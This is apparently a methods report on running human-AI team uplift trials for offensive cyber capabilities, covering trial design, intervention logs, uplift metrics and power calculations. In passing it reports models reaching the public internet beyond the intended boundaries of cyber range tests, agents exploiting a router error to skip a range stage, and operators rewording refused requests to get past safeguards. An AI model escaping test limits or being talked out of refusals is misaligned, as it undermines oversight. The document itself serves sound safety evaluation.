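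The guidelines recommend measuring each person's expertise and skill with AI beforehand, grouping similar people, and randomly assigning the members of each group to work with or without AI. This prevents a small trial from placing most of its best hackers on one side by chance. Both sides should use the same kind of machine with the same conventional tools. If only the AI side receives a well-equipped attack machine, the result will reflect the effects of both the equipment and the agent.

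Some people will not do what their group requires. A participant without AI may secretly consult a chatbot, and an operator may start the agent and ignore it. The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, because removing rule-breakers afterwards can make the groups unequal again. The assessor can use screen recordings and activity logs to see how common the problem was, and allow for it in a second analysis. The assessor should also decide in advance whether people without AI may read the AI-written answers that search engines now display.

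The agent-alone condition has no people to assign, so the assessor should randomise the schedule instead, mixing agent-alone and team runs over the same weeks. If all the agent-alone runs came first, any later change to the model service or the network would look like an effect of the operators.

Operators improve with practice. By the fourth task, they know how the agent tends to fail, and they may recognise a trick from the second task. Practice won't favour particular tasks if each person gets them in a different order and each task appears equally often in each of the four positions. No two tasks should share a password or a planted weakness. Participants should not learn the solutions until everyone has finished, and they should agree not to discuss the tasks with each other.

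People who grade the results should not know which condition produced them. The guidelines advise removing identifying details, shuffling the outputs and checking that graders agree, with a reliability score above 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement). Vaccaro and colleagues add that the assessor should state beforehand which factors are most likely to affect the outcome, including training, the scaffold and how much computing the model may use.

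### Keeping the runs comparable

In RAND's retest, one agent used another's progress. To prevent this, every run should start from a saved copy of the network, and an automatic check should confirm that the copy matches the original. The agent's files and notes also need to be cleared, as does anything the defenders have learned. Operators will still remember tasks they have done, which is another reason to give each person a task only once.

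Internet access needs particular care. OpenAI has described incidents in which its models reached the public internet during third-party cyber tests, including range tests at AISI, and went beyond the intended boundaries. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also saw agents retrieve published solutions. If the attacker described in the operator profile would have web access, evaluators can provide it through a filter that blocks solutions, keeps attacks inside the range and records every request. The same filter should apply to the solo agent, the operators and the people without AI.

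The solo and team runs must use the same model and scaffold. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its public name, so the assessor should ask for a fixed version and record its identifier in every run. If the developer withdraws that version halfway through, the assessor will need to repeat the solo runs on the new one. Model changes were among the difficulties reported in the guidelines' interviews with 16 people who have run trials of this kind.

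The same model can refuse more often in one condition than in another. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it assesses as higher risk. An operator who rewords a refused request ten times might move an account into that group, which would lead to more refusals in every later run on the account. Refusal rates also differ between models. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

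The assessor can reasonably switch safeguards off in every condition or leave them on in every condition. Switching them off, as AISI did, measures what an attacker could do after stealing the model or defeating its protections. If they are left on, with accounts of the same type and a new account for each run, then talking the model out of a refusal counts as part of what the operator adds. Having safeguards on in some conditions and off in others would credit operators with the effect of the safeguards, or hide that effect.

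### Recording each intervention

A log of interventions shows what the operators did and makes it possible to check the result. For every intervention, it should record:

- the time, the exact message or command, and what the agent was doing
- the points scored so far and the model fees spent so far
- the operator's reason, in one sentence written at that moment
- the kind of help, such as a repair, a fact, a change of method or a step done by hand
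- how many minutes the operator spent reading and thinking beforehand

The cost used for A⁺ should include the time an operator spends reading the agent's output. If an operator reads for three hours and sends one message, all three hours should count. The log should also record when an operator checks the run and decides to do nothing, since leaving a good run alone takes judgement too. Two people who do not know the outcome should independently label the kinds of help.

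If the software saves the network and the agent's conversation just before each intervention, the assessor can later resume the run from that point without the operator's help. This is a version of the matched pairs that Shao and colleagues used. If the agent recovers by itself in most of the resumed runs, it did not need the operator at that moment, even if the message seemed useful.

### An example trial

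The design below uses the lone criminal from the earlier operator profile. All the numbers are illustrative.

The assessor starts with 20 company networks, each with the same AI defender and ten scoring points between the first foothold and full control. The agent attempts each network alone four times. The assessor keeps 12 networks, eight that the agent solved once or twice and four that it never solved but made some progress on. The assessor then runs a pilot with four people, who take no further part in the study, to check the instructions, the reset procedure and the logging.

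The trial recruits 48 people, ranks them by their scores on the entry tests, and divides them into 12 groups of four people with similar scores. Random assignment within each group determines who works without AI, who may only give the AI hints, and which two people may direct it fully.

| Condition | People | Runs per network | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI (H) | 12 | 4 | 48 |
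| Agent alone, first attempt (A) | – | 8 | 96 |
| Agent alone, four further attempts (for A⁺) | – | 32 | 384 |
| Agent with repairs only | Technicians on call | 4 | 48 |
| Agent with hints only | 12 | 4 | 48 |
| Agent with full direction (T) | 24 | 8 | 96 |

Each participant attacks four of the 12 networks over two weeks. A run lasts up to three days and takes up to ten hours of the person's attention, so four runs can fill the 40 hours in the profile. The agent can keep working overnight. Every run that uses the agent has a $200 limit on model fees.

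An operator paid $80 an hour costs up to $800 per run, as much as four more solo attempts, so A⁺ comes from sets of five attempts. The 480 solo attempts form eight sets for each network, and the first attempt in each set also supplies A. A set succeeds if any of its five attempts gains full control. If operators use only five hours per run, the assessor should instead compare T with the score after three attempts.

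The main result is the share of networks fully controlled under full direction, compared with the shares under A and A⁺. Points, time and cost are secondary. Before the first run, the assessor records these choices and the rules for excluding a run, for example if the range itself crashes. The assessor also needs a power calculation, based on the smallest difference that would matter, to check whether 24 operators are enough.

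Model fees would come to at most $150,400, including the screening runs. Wages would be $192,000, including ten hours of practice for each participant. The profile also includes a bonus of a week's pay, or $3,200, for each completed attack, so 60 completed attacks would double the wage bill. Building the networks would cost extra and could take longer than everything else, judging by the five months AISI spent on Zero Energy.

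An assessor with less money should first drop the hints group and the repair runs, which reduces the number of participants to 36. Dropping the people without AI saves more, but then the trial can't measure uplift or synergy. The assessor should cut the number of networks last, because even many runs on three or four networks would be weak evidence of how operators would do on a different one.

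## Calculating the team's advantage

Once a trial has produced H, A and T, the assessor must calculate how much the operator added. Several formulas do this, and the choice between them can make the same result look small or enormous. The assessor must also judge whether the trial was large enough to distinguish an advantage from chance.

### Differences, ratios and odds

In the campus contest, A was 12/17 and T was 14/17. The difference, T − A, is 2/17, or about 12 percentage points. The ratio, T/A, is 14/12, or about 1.17.

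The odds ratio divides the team's ratio of successes to failures by the agent's. The team solved 14 challenges and failed 3, while the agent solved 12 and failed 5, so the odds ratio is (14/3) ÷ (12/5) = 1.94. The team solved only 1.17 times as many challenges as the agent (14/12), so it would be badly wrong to read the odds ratio as meaning that the team solved nearly twice as many.

Because T cannot exceed 1, T/A cannot exceed 1/A, which is 1.42 in this contest and 1.05 for an agent that solves 95% of the tasks alone. If T/A falls from one model to the next, operators may be contributing less, or A may have risen. The odds ratio has no upper limit, but it becomes infinite if the team solves every task. When success rates are close to 1, a useful measure is the share of the agent's failures that the team removed, (T − A)/(1 − A), which is 2/5, or 40%, in this contest.

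When A is close to zero, the ratio has the opposite problem. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) measured all three scores on programming tasks. Forty-five students and recent graduates each did two tasks with a coding agent and two without it. They passed 31.11% of the tasks with the agent and 18.89% without it. The agent alone, running Claude Sonnet 4, passed three of 450 attempts (0.67%).

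| Measure | Formula | Campus contest | Coding study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | U = T/H | No H | 1.65 |
| Synergy | S = T/max(H, A) | No H | 1.65 |
| Team advantage, difference | T − A | 12 points | 30 points |
| Team advantage, ratio | T/A | 1.17 | 47 |
| Team advantage, odds ratio | [T/(1 − T)] ÷ [A/(1 − A)] | 1.94 | 67 |

The ratio of 47 is sensitive to chance because it depends on just three runs. The 95% interval for A goes from 0.23% to 1.94%, and dividing T by each end gives ratios of 135 and 16. Over the same interval, the difference between T and A changes only from 31 to 29 percentage points. Luo and colleagues also ran a version in which a researcher fixed procedural failures but gave no help with the problem itself. That raised the agent's score to 2.89%, cut the ratio to 11 and left the difference at 28 points.

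Luo and colleagues also selected tasks in a way that made a large T/A almost certain. They accepted a task template only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its test versions and every other leading model solved at most 10%. This filter suits their aim of finding tasks that need both a person and an AI, but the resulting T/A is of little use for judging ordinary programming. They add that the need for a person depends on the model, so stronger agents may solve some of these tasks alone.

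Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 4.16 for novices with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which is easily mistaken for a ratio of success rates. From a starting accuracy of 5%, that interval means a rise to between about 12% and 27%, or 2.4 to 5.3 times the starting accuracy. The two kinds of ratio are fairly close when success is rare but differ greatly when it is common, as in the campus contest.

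When nobody succeeds without AI, calculating uplift (U = T/H) means dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the AI has enabled someone to do what they previously couldn't, and say that it deserves the highest level of scrutiny. However, if none of 12 people succeed without AI, the true success rate could still be as high as about 22%. Suppose that three of 12 people succeed with AI and none of 12 without it. U is infinite, but even if the AI made no difference, all three successes would fall in the AI group about 11% of the time.

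U also has a ceiling of 1/H. Vaccaro and colleagues offer U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If people without AI succeed more than 20% of the time, even a model that made every attacker successful could not reach that level. They also say that U allows comparisons between studies that use different measures, including ratings of quality, but this fails when the zero on the scale is arbitrary. If graders mark plans from 1 to 5 and the average rises from 2 to 4, U is 2. If they number the same grades from 0 to 4, the average rises from 1 to 3 and U is 3.

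Because S uses average scores, a team can meet the standard for synergy and still solve fewer tasks than its members could by dividing them up. Suppose that people solve five of ten tasks, the agent solves the other five, and the team solves seven. S is 1.4, but the team would have solved all ten if each task had gone to whichever party could solve it.

For a dangerous-capability test, T − A is usually the best main measure because it keeps its meaning at both ends of the scale and can be negative. The raw counts behind H, A and T should appear next to it so that readers can calculate the other measures. A ratio is also useful when successes are rare. A rise from 1% to 3% is two percentage points, but it triples the expected number of successful attacks if attackers make the same number of attempts.

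### The value of another human minute

All these formulas use one amount of human time and one computing budget, although a real attacker can choose both. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, which explains Haupt and Brynjolfsson's centaur evaluations, uses a production function from economics:

Y = f(K, L)

Performance is Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. The human score is H = f(0, L), the agent's solo score is A = f(K, 0) and the team score is T = f(K, L). The lab recommends reporting how much performance changes with one more minute of human time, ∂f/∂L, and with a little more computing, ∂f/∂K. The lab is still preparing its own trials, so the numbers below are invented.

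| Operator's time per run | Success rate | Gain per extra hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | – |
| 1 hour | 42% | 12 points |
| 3 hours | 50% | 4 points |
| 10 hours | 52% | 0.3 points |

The first hour adds 12 points, while each of the last seven adds about 0.3. The curve is nearly flat by the end, so a longer trial with the same kind of operator would probably not raise T much. If the curve were still rising steeply at ten hours, T would be too low an estimate for a more patient attacker.

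The curve also suggests that an attacker would gain more by spreading their time across several runs. Spending ten hours on one run raises its chance of success from 30% to 52%, an expected gain of 0.22 successful attacks. Spending one hour on each of ten runs would gain 0.12 per run, or 1.2 in all, although ten runs cost more in model fees. A trial that reported only the ten-hour score would not show this difference.

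An attacker should stop paying for people and buy computing instead when the same money would add more points that way. Suppose an operator costs $80 an hour, and $80 of extra model fees would add six points at any level of human time. The operator's first hour adds more than six points, but the second adds fewer, so the attacker should pay for only the first. The matched solo score, A⁺, extends this comparison to a whole run by spending the operator's pay on computing. If K is in dollars and w is the price of a minute of the operator's time, then A⁺ = f(K + wL, 0), and the operator was worth the money if T − A⁺ is positive.

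Assessors should estimate this curve by setting different time limits at random, rather than from the time that operators chose to spend. Operators spend longest on runs that are going badly, so a plot of success against chosen time might suggest that their help makes success less likely.

### Score against spending

In July 2026, METR compared people and agents by how much money they spend. It plots the score an agent reaches as spending rises, s_A(x), and the score people reach for the same money, s_H(x). The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as people.

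METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It used interviews with two regular contributors and an AI's estimates of the work behind past entries to calculate that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or very roughly $2,500. After more than $10,000 of spending on agents, their horizons were between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains early and then slowed.

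Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and the estimate of human costs is rough, so the shape of the curves is more useful to an assessor than the dollar figures. The better agents beat people at small budgets and lost to them at large ones, so a test at a single budget could have shown either side ahead. A hacking trial with a $200 limit may likewise understate or overstate what people add at $2,000.

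These horizons measure agents working alone. METR expects a team to match or beat both people and agents at every budget if people use the agents efficiently. It notes that this doesn't always happen, as its own trial with software developers showed. It would prefer to measure the team's curve in an experiment, but considers such experiments hard to organise.

The same measures apply to a team, as long as its spending includes wages, model fees and any other costs. But if the team beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and there is no finite horizon. Whichever side is better, the assessor can still compare what each spends to reach the same score, provided both can reach it. If people need $8,000 to take control of a network and a team needs $2,000, the team costs a quarter as much.

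For tasks that either succeed or fail, a related measure divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. In the earlier example, the agent succeeded 30% of the time at $20 an attempt, or $67 per success. The team succeeded 70% of the time at $100 an attempt, or $143 per success. On a harder task, the agent might succeed 2% of the time and the team 40%. The agent would then cost $1,000 per success and the team $250. Like A⁺, this measure assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success.

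METR recommends telling people and agents their budget from the start, because they plan differently for a day than for a week. It also warns that, for the same reason, a score recorded halfway through a long run may differ from the final score of a run with half the budget.

### How many attempts a trial needs

A trial's power is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference really exists. Suppose that an agent's true success rate is 12/17 (71%) and a team's is 14/17 (82%). The number of independent attempts needed in each condition is

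n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(A(1 − A) + T(1 − T))]² ÷ (T − A)²

Here p̄ is the average of A and T, which is 13/17. z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, at which a trial would report a difference 5% of the time when there is none. z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.645 for 95%.

For 80% power, the top of the formula is (1.176 + 0.500)² = 2.81 and the bottom is 0.0138, so each condition needs about 203 attempts. For 95% power, each needs about 335. A trial with 17 attempts in each condition would have at best about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the difference. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that makes this kind of calculation for comparisons of AI models.

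Attempts by the same operator are rarely independent, because a skilled operator tends to do well in all of them. Four attempts by one operator therefore give less information than four attempts by different operators. A common correction multiplies the required number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per operator and ρ is how strongly one operator's results resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With four attempts per operator and ρ = 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6. The team condition then needs about 325 attempts (82 operators) for 80% power and 536 attempts (134 operators) for 95%.

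Repeated attempts at the same task have the same problem. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) reports a reading test with several questions about each passage. Its standard error (the typical size of the random error in a result) was three times as large once the calculation allowed for related questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Because a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the result, the correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

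Using the same tasks in both conditions, on the other hand, makes a trial more precise. The assessor subtracts A from T on each task and averages the differences, so that variation in difficulty largely cancels out. Miller recommends this paired analysis for comparing models. If two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's own example puts the saving at a third, but the figures in it give a half.)

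Suppose an operator turns failure into success on just under 15% of the tasks and success into failure on 3%, for the same net gain of 12 percentage points. With one attempt per task in each condition, a paired trial needs about 98 tasks for 80% power and 161 for 95%. An unpaired trial needs 203 and 335 attempts in each condition, respectively.

A small paired trial still has little statistical power. The simplest analysis is a sign test, which counts only the tasks where the two results differ. Luo and colleagues used one to compare people with and without the coding agent. If operators changed the result on two tasks, both for the better, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided half the time. They would have to improve the result on six tasks and worsen it on none to reach the usual standard of significance.

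### Allowing for people and tasks together

In most team trials, the same person attempts several tasks and several people attempt each task. A mixed-effects model can handle both kinds of overlap at once:

log odds of success = α + β × team + person effect + task effect + task-specific advantage

"Team" is 1 for runs with an operator and 0 for solo runs, and the person effect applies only to runs with an operator. The last term lets operators help more on some tasks than on others. Raising *e* to the power β gives an odds ratio for a typical person and task. The assessor should convert this ratio back into success rates, partly because it is usually larger than the one calculated from the overall averages.

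*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends such models for AI benchmarks. In NIST's comparison using results from 22 language models, they often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, but they require more assumptions. One is that results are equally similar within every group of related questions, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains. The paper suggests comparing the statistical model's result with a standard error that doesn't make this assumption. In a team trial, a large gap between the two would be a reason to look at the results for each network.

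NIST also separates performance on the tasks in a test from performance on the wider set of tasks they represent. An assessor usually cares about the wider set, because attackers will not choose the same 12 networks that were used in the trial. The estimate for the wider set is less certain, since the operators may have been unusually helpful on those 12.

The example trial described earlier still needs its power calculation. Each of the 12 networks gets eight runs under full direction and, if all the solo attempts count towards A, 40 solo runs. Miller's formula for paired comparisons, with an added term for differences between operators, gives the variance of the measured advantage:

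Var(T − A) = (ω² + σ_A²/40 + σ_T²/8)/12 + σ_P²/24

The first term, ω², measures how much the true advantage varies between networks. The next two, σ_A² and σ_T², measure the luck in solo and team runs, and σ_P² measures how much operators differ. The assessor would estimate these from the pilot and from earlier trials. Reasonable guesses are 0.04 for ω² (a standard deviation of 20 points), 0.15 for σ_A², 0.18 for σ_T² and 0.0225 for σ_P² (15 points). The variance is then 0.0065, and its square root, the standard error, is eight points. The smallest advantage the trial can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors for 80% power or 3.6 for 95%.

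| Design | Team runs | Detectable at 80% power | Detectable at 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 networks, 24 operators | 96 | 23 points | 29 points |
| 24 networks, 24 operators | 96 | 19 points | 25 points |
| 12 networks, 48 operators | 192 | 20 points | 26 points |

Twenty-four operators are enough to detect a large advantage but too few to detect a 12-point one. Spreading the same number of runs over twice as many networks helps slightly more than hiring twice as many operators. The figures slightly overstate how well the test can detect an advantage, because 12 networks give only a rough estimate of how much the advantage varies.

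If the conclusion covers only those 12 networks, ω² drops out and the trial could detect a difference of 16 points at 80% power. An assessor who treated all the runs as unrelated would expect to detect 15 points (assuming A is about 25% and T about 45%) and would wrongly apply that figure to other networks.

### Why a missed advantage costs more

Most research treats a false alarm as the worse error and accepts a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety tests should reverse these priorities. A false alarm may lead a developer to delay a release or add unnecessary safeguards, but a missed effect may lead it to release a model that helps somebody carry out a catastrophic attack. They therefore recommend at least 95% power.

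An assessor who can't add more runs can also reduce the chance of missing a real advantage by accepting more false alarms. Under the usual rules, the trial with 203 attempts in each condition has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding that the team does better and a 20% chance of missing a real 12-point advantage. Allowing a 10% chance of a false alarm lowers the chance of a miss to about 6%.

Suppose the advantage has a 30% chance of being real and a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. The expected harm under the usual standard is 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 + 0.7 × 0.025 = 1.22, where 1 is the harm from one false alarm. Under the looser standard, it is 0.46. The assessor must choose the standard before seeing the results, so that they can't pick whichever one gives the answer they prefer.

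Testing many outcomes at once creates a similar choice, because strict corrections for multiple tests reduce false alarms but can hide a real danger. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask for results both with and without the corrections.

### "Not significant" does not mean "no advantage"

A result that is not significant could fairly easily be due to luck. The operators may have added nothing, or the trial may have been too small to show what they added. If the true advantage were 12 points, the example trial would still give a non-significant result about two times in three. An assessor who then used the solo score in place of T would underestimate the danger.

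To show that an advantage is small, the assessor needs an equivalence test. Before the trial, the assessor sets a margin, which is the smallest advantage that would matter. The usual method, two one-sided tests, then checks whether the whole 90% interval lies between that margin and its negative. The upper end matters most for a risk assessment, because a team that does much worse than the agent adds no danger. The table uses a margin of ten points.

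| Estimate of T − A | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +15 points | +8 to +22 | Operators help, and the advantage may be large |
| +6 points | +3 to +9 | Operators help, but by less than the margin |
| +2 points | −5 to +9 | Any advantage is below the margin |
| +6 points | −7 to +19 | The trial is inconclusive |

Neither of the last two results is statistically significant, but only the first is reassuring, because it rules out an advantage above the ten-point margin. The example trial could not do this. Its 90% interval extends 13 points either way, so even an estimate of zero would not rule out an advantage above ten points. To have an 80% chance of ruling out an advantage that large when the true advantage is zero, the trial would need about four times as many networks and operators.

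*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two further checks from an earlier study of AI output quality. The first compares two samples from the same model, which have no true difference. In a team trial, the assessor could split the solo runs into two groups at random and confirm that the analysis finds no advantage. The second applies the method to a known effect. For this, the assessor could use a hint that gives away most of the solution. If the trial can't detect the effect of that hint, it is unlikely to detect subtler help.

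Past uplift studies show why small trials need these checks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) lists an eight-person laboratory study that found "no evidence of uplift". If the eight were split evenly, the result could have been statistically significant only if all four people with AI succeeded and all four without it failed.

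Vaccaro and colleagues list another comparison that is easy to misread. In Anthropic's trials of planning how to acquire biological weapons, uplift was 2.5 with Claude Opus 4, which was statistically significant, and 1.7 with Claude Sonnet 4, which was not. The Sonnet 4 result doesn't show that the model gave no help, and showing that it helped less than Opus 4 would require comparing the two models directly.

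In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people with AI were 0.79 times as likely as those without it to complete the core tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a model that allowed for differences between people and tasks, and estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps on a typical task. They built the model after seeing the low completion rates, so this estimate is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would give, but it is hard to reconcile with a headline that AI made no difference.

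Significant and nonsignificant results may differ only slightly, as the trial's cell-growing task shows. In that task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The first comparison is more trustworthy because it keeps everyone in their original group, but the two results don't show that AI was useless in the first comparison and useful in the second.

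Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of its own trial, reports that AI gave no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure, then describes the positive trend in the smaller steps. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) is even more cautious about a hacking trial in which everyone worked first without AI and then with it on a new challenge. The differences were not significant for novices (p = 0.34) or experts (p = 0.75), and the paper says that the results cannot separate the effect of AI from chance or flaws in the design.

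Even a precise result applies only to the AI that the trial tested. Within months of the chatbot trial by Aguirre and colleagues, the retest by Sperisen and colleagues showed that agents could do far more.

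## Cheaper substitutes for trials with people

The example trial would cost more than $340,000 in model fees and wages before any bonuses, and building its networks could take months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the trial could easily finish after the developer had released a newer model. An assessor with less time or money can use a cheaper substitute for the operator, such as a prepared hint, an expert who only picks among the agent's ideas, or a second AI model that plays the operator. Each substitute covers only part of what an operator does, and misreading the results from some of them leads to badly wrong conclusions.

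### Prepared hints

The simplest substitute is to write the operator's help in advance and add it to the agent's first instruction. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* for 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. They prepared three levels of information. The last column below is an interpretation, not part of their study.

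| Level | Web applications | Company networks | Who might know this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The address of the entry machine | Anyone |
| 1 | Also which pages are vulnerable | Also a map of the network | A former employee, or someone who has already explored the target |
| 2 | Also the type of each vulnerability | Also specific known flaws and further hints | Someone who knows the software and its weaknesses well |

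The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. Even then, it failed two thirds of the web tasks, so it often needed more than hints.

A hinted score may overestimate T because the person who wrote the hint knew the answer, or underestimate it because the hint is given once, at the start, and is not adjusted to what the agent does next. The score is best read as what the agent could do with an operator who knew that particular fact. The assessor must then judge whether the operator in the profile would know it. The lone criminal in the earlier profile has only an outsider's knowledge, so the level 2 results would not apply to that person.

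Some developers' cyber tests already contain hints of this kind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the agent in ExploitBench receives a short description of the bug and the patch. ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges, also supplies an input that triggers the bug, and the agent has to turn it into a working attack. In both tests, somebody has already found the bug, and finding it is a large part of a real attacker's work. The "solo" score is therefore closer to that of an agent whose operator has supplied a vulnerability.

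An assessor could measure how much this information helps by removing it and running the same challenges again. The assessor would also need to check the logs, because an agent may ignore the hint. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw described to it, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

### Subtasks

Researchers can also split a long attack into steps and count how many an agent completes. AISI does this with a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. With a budget of 10 million tokens (fragments of text), the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best single run completed 22 steps.

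The step where the agent's runs tend to stop is a good place to look for a team advantage. The assessor can start the agent just after that step, as if an operator had done it by hand, and see how far the agent gets. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the agent completes the third 5% of the time and each of the others 90% of the time, provided it has completed the earlier steps. Its chance of finishing alone is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 3%. If an operator can always do the third step, the team's chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

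This calculation assumes only one route to the goal. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested that assumption on ten harmless tasks, such as debugging a program, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They ran each task and each subtask 100 times. When they required the agent to complete every subtask in the set order, multiplying the subtask rates gave a good estimate of the overall rate. When they graded only the final answer, the estimate was usually too low, and for seven of the ten tasks the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval. In one task, about quantities of the gas freon, the estimate was 56%, but the agent succeeded 91% of the time.

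Agents find routes the test's designers did not plan, as both Astra models did when a router error let them skip the first stage of AISI's Zero Energy range. In the five-step example, an agent that could bypass the third step would have a much better chance than 3%, and the operator would add much less than 63 points.

High scores on separate small tasks can make an agent look better at long attacks than it is. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra always succeeded on small network-attack and exploitation tasks but averaged 59% on multi-stage operations. The older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on the network-attack tasks and 85% on the exploitation tasks, but only 27% on the operations. Small differences per step compound over a long attack. If an attack has ten equally hard steps, raising the success rate for each step from 88% to 95% raises the rate for the whole attack from 28% to 60%. An operator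 who catches an occasional mistake could have a similar effect, which would hardly show in a test of single steps.

### Letting an expert choose the agent's next action

A third method keeps a real person but only lets them choose among actions the agent proposes. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in 2024 to estimate how often an agent would succeed alone at tasks it almost never completes. At each step, the agent produces N possible actions, and software ranks them by the probability the model assigns to each, highest first. An expert reads down the list and picks the first action that should make progress. The agent carries it out, and the process repeats.

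Picking the i-th action counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, which is meant to measure how much information the expert supplied. In information theory, a choice with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so the formula treats 1/(i(i + 1)) as the probability that the agent would have taken the i-th action without help. These probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1 over an infinite list. If a task takes three steps and the expert picks the first, third and second actions, the choices count as 1, about 3.6 and about 2.6 bits.

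| Step | Action picked | Assumed probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Third | 1/12 | 3.58 |
| 3 | Second | 1/6 | 2.58 |
| Whole task | – | 1/144 | 7.17 |

The method would therefore put the agent's unaided success rate at 1/144, or 0.7%.

The formula is flawed in the first row, where it counts one bit of help and halves the estimated success rate even though the agent's first idea is fine. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right on its first try, it needs no help, but the formula estimates its success rate at 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024.

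Højmark and colleagues compared these estimates with the agents' real success rates on the same ten tasks, sampling 16 actions at each step. The estimates were too low for every task. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Solved alone | Estimate from the expert's picks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 0.4% |
| Analysing a file of food sales | 95% | 5.5% |
| Calculating freon quantities | 91% | 0.2% |
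| Writing a program for a number sequence | 76% | 13.8% |
| Debugging a program | 40% | 5.0% |
| Modifying a script twice | 3% | 0.8% |

The doubling task has eight parts, and eight first picks would give 0.4% (1/256), so the expert may never have overruled the agent in that task. The researchers made only three assisted runs per task. They also left failed runs out of the average, but that should have made the estimates higher.

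No simple correction can fix the method, because it ranks tasks in the wrong order. It gives the doubling task, which the agent nearly always solved, a lower estimated success rate than the script task, which the agent nearly always failed. Højmark and colleagues explain why any conversion from bits to success rates must fail. Adding trivial steps to an easy task raises its bit count one bit at a time until it equals that of a hard task, although the easy task is still easy.

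This error is in the worst direction for a dangerous-capability test because it makes a capable agent look harmless on its own. It also inflates the team advantage, T − A, because A is too low.

A better weight for each step is the agent's chance of choosing a useful action. The expert can estimate this by marking every action in the list that would make progress, instead of stopping at the first. If 15 of the 16 actions would make progress, the weight is 15/16, and ten such steps give an estimate of 52% instead of 0.1%. This version still assumes that an unmarked action ruins the run. Agents often recover from mistakes, so the estimate may still be too low.

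The same log is more useful as a record of how much help the agent needed to succeed. In the three-step example, the expert agreed with the agent once, overruled it twice and contributed no ideas. Subtracting the bit counted for agreeing leaves 0, 2.58 and 1.58 bits for the three steps, or 4.17 in all. Accepting the agent's first pick ten times then adds 0 bits, as it should. If the next model succeeds at the same task with 0 bits of help, it no longer needs this expert's judgement there.

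The adjusted figure should not be converted back into a success rate. It does not measure skill either, because picking the third action might take a specialist or just somebody who notices a misspelt file name. The expert should therefore write down the reason for each choice. The log should also mark steps where none of the 16 actions would work, because an operator would have to supply their own idea there.

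The share of runs that succeed in this way is a team score for an operator who can choose the model's actions but not type any. If the expert chooses well, somebody with the same expertise and more freedom could probably do at least as well. The work is slow because an attack with 500 steps would produce 8,000 actions to read, so an assessor should use the method only where solo runs stall. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which an outside evaluator may not be able to get.

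### Simulated operators

A second AI model can play the operator, which allows far more sessions than any trial with people. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions on 38 archaeology tasks, with an agent analysing data alone or with one or two simulated colleagues, a data specialist and a researcher.

| Team | Average score (0 to 1) |
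|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 |
| With the data specialist | 0.69 |
| With the researcher | 0.68 |
| With both | 0.63 |
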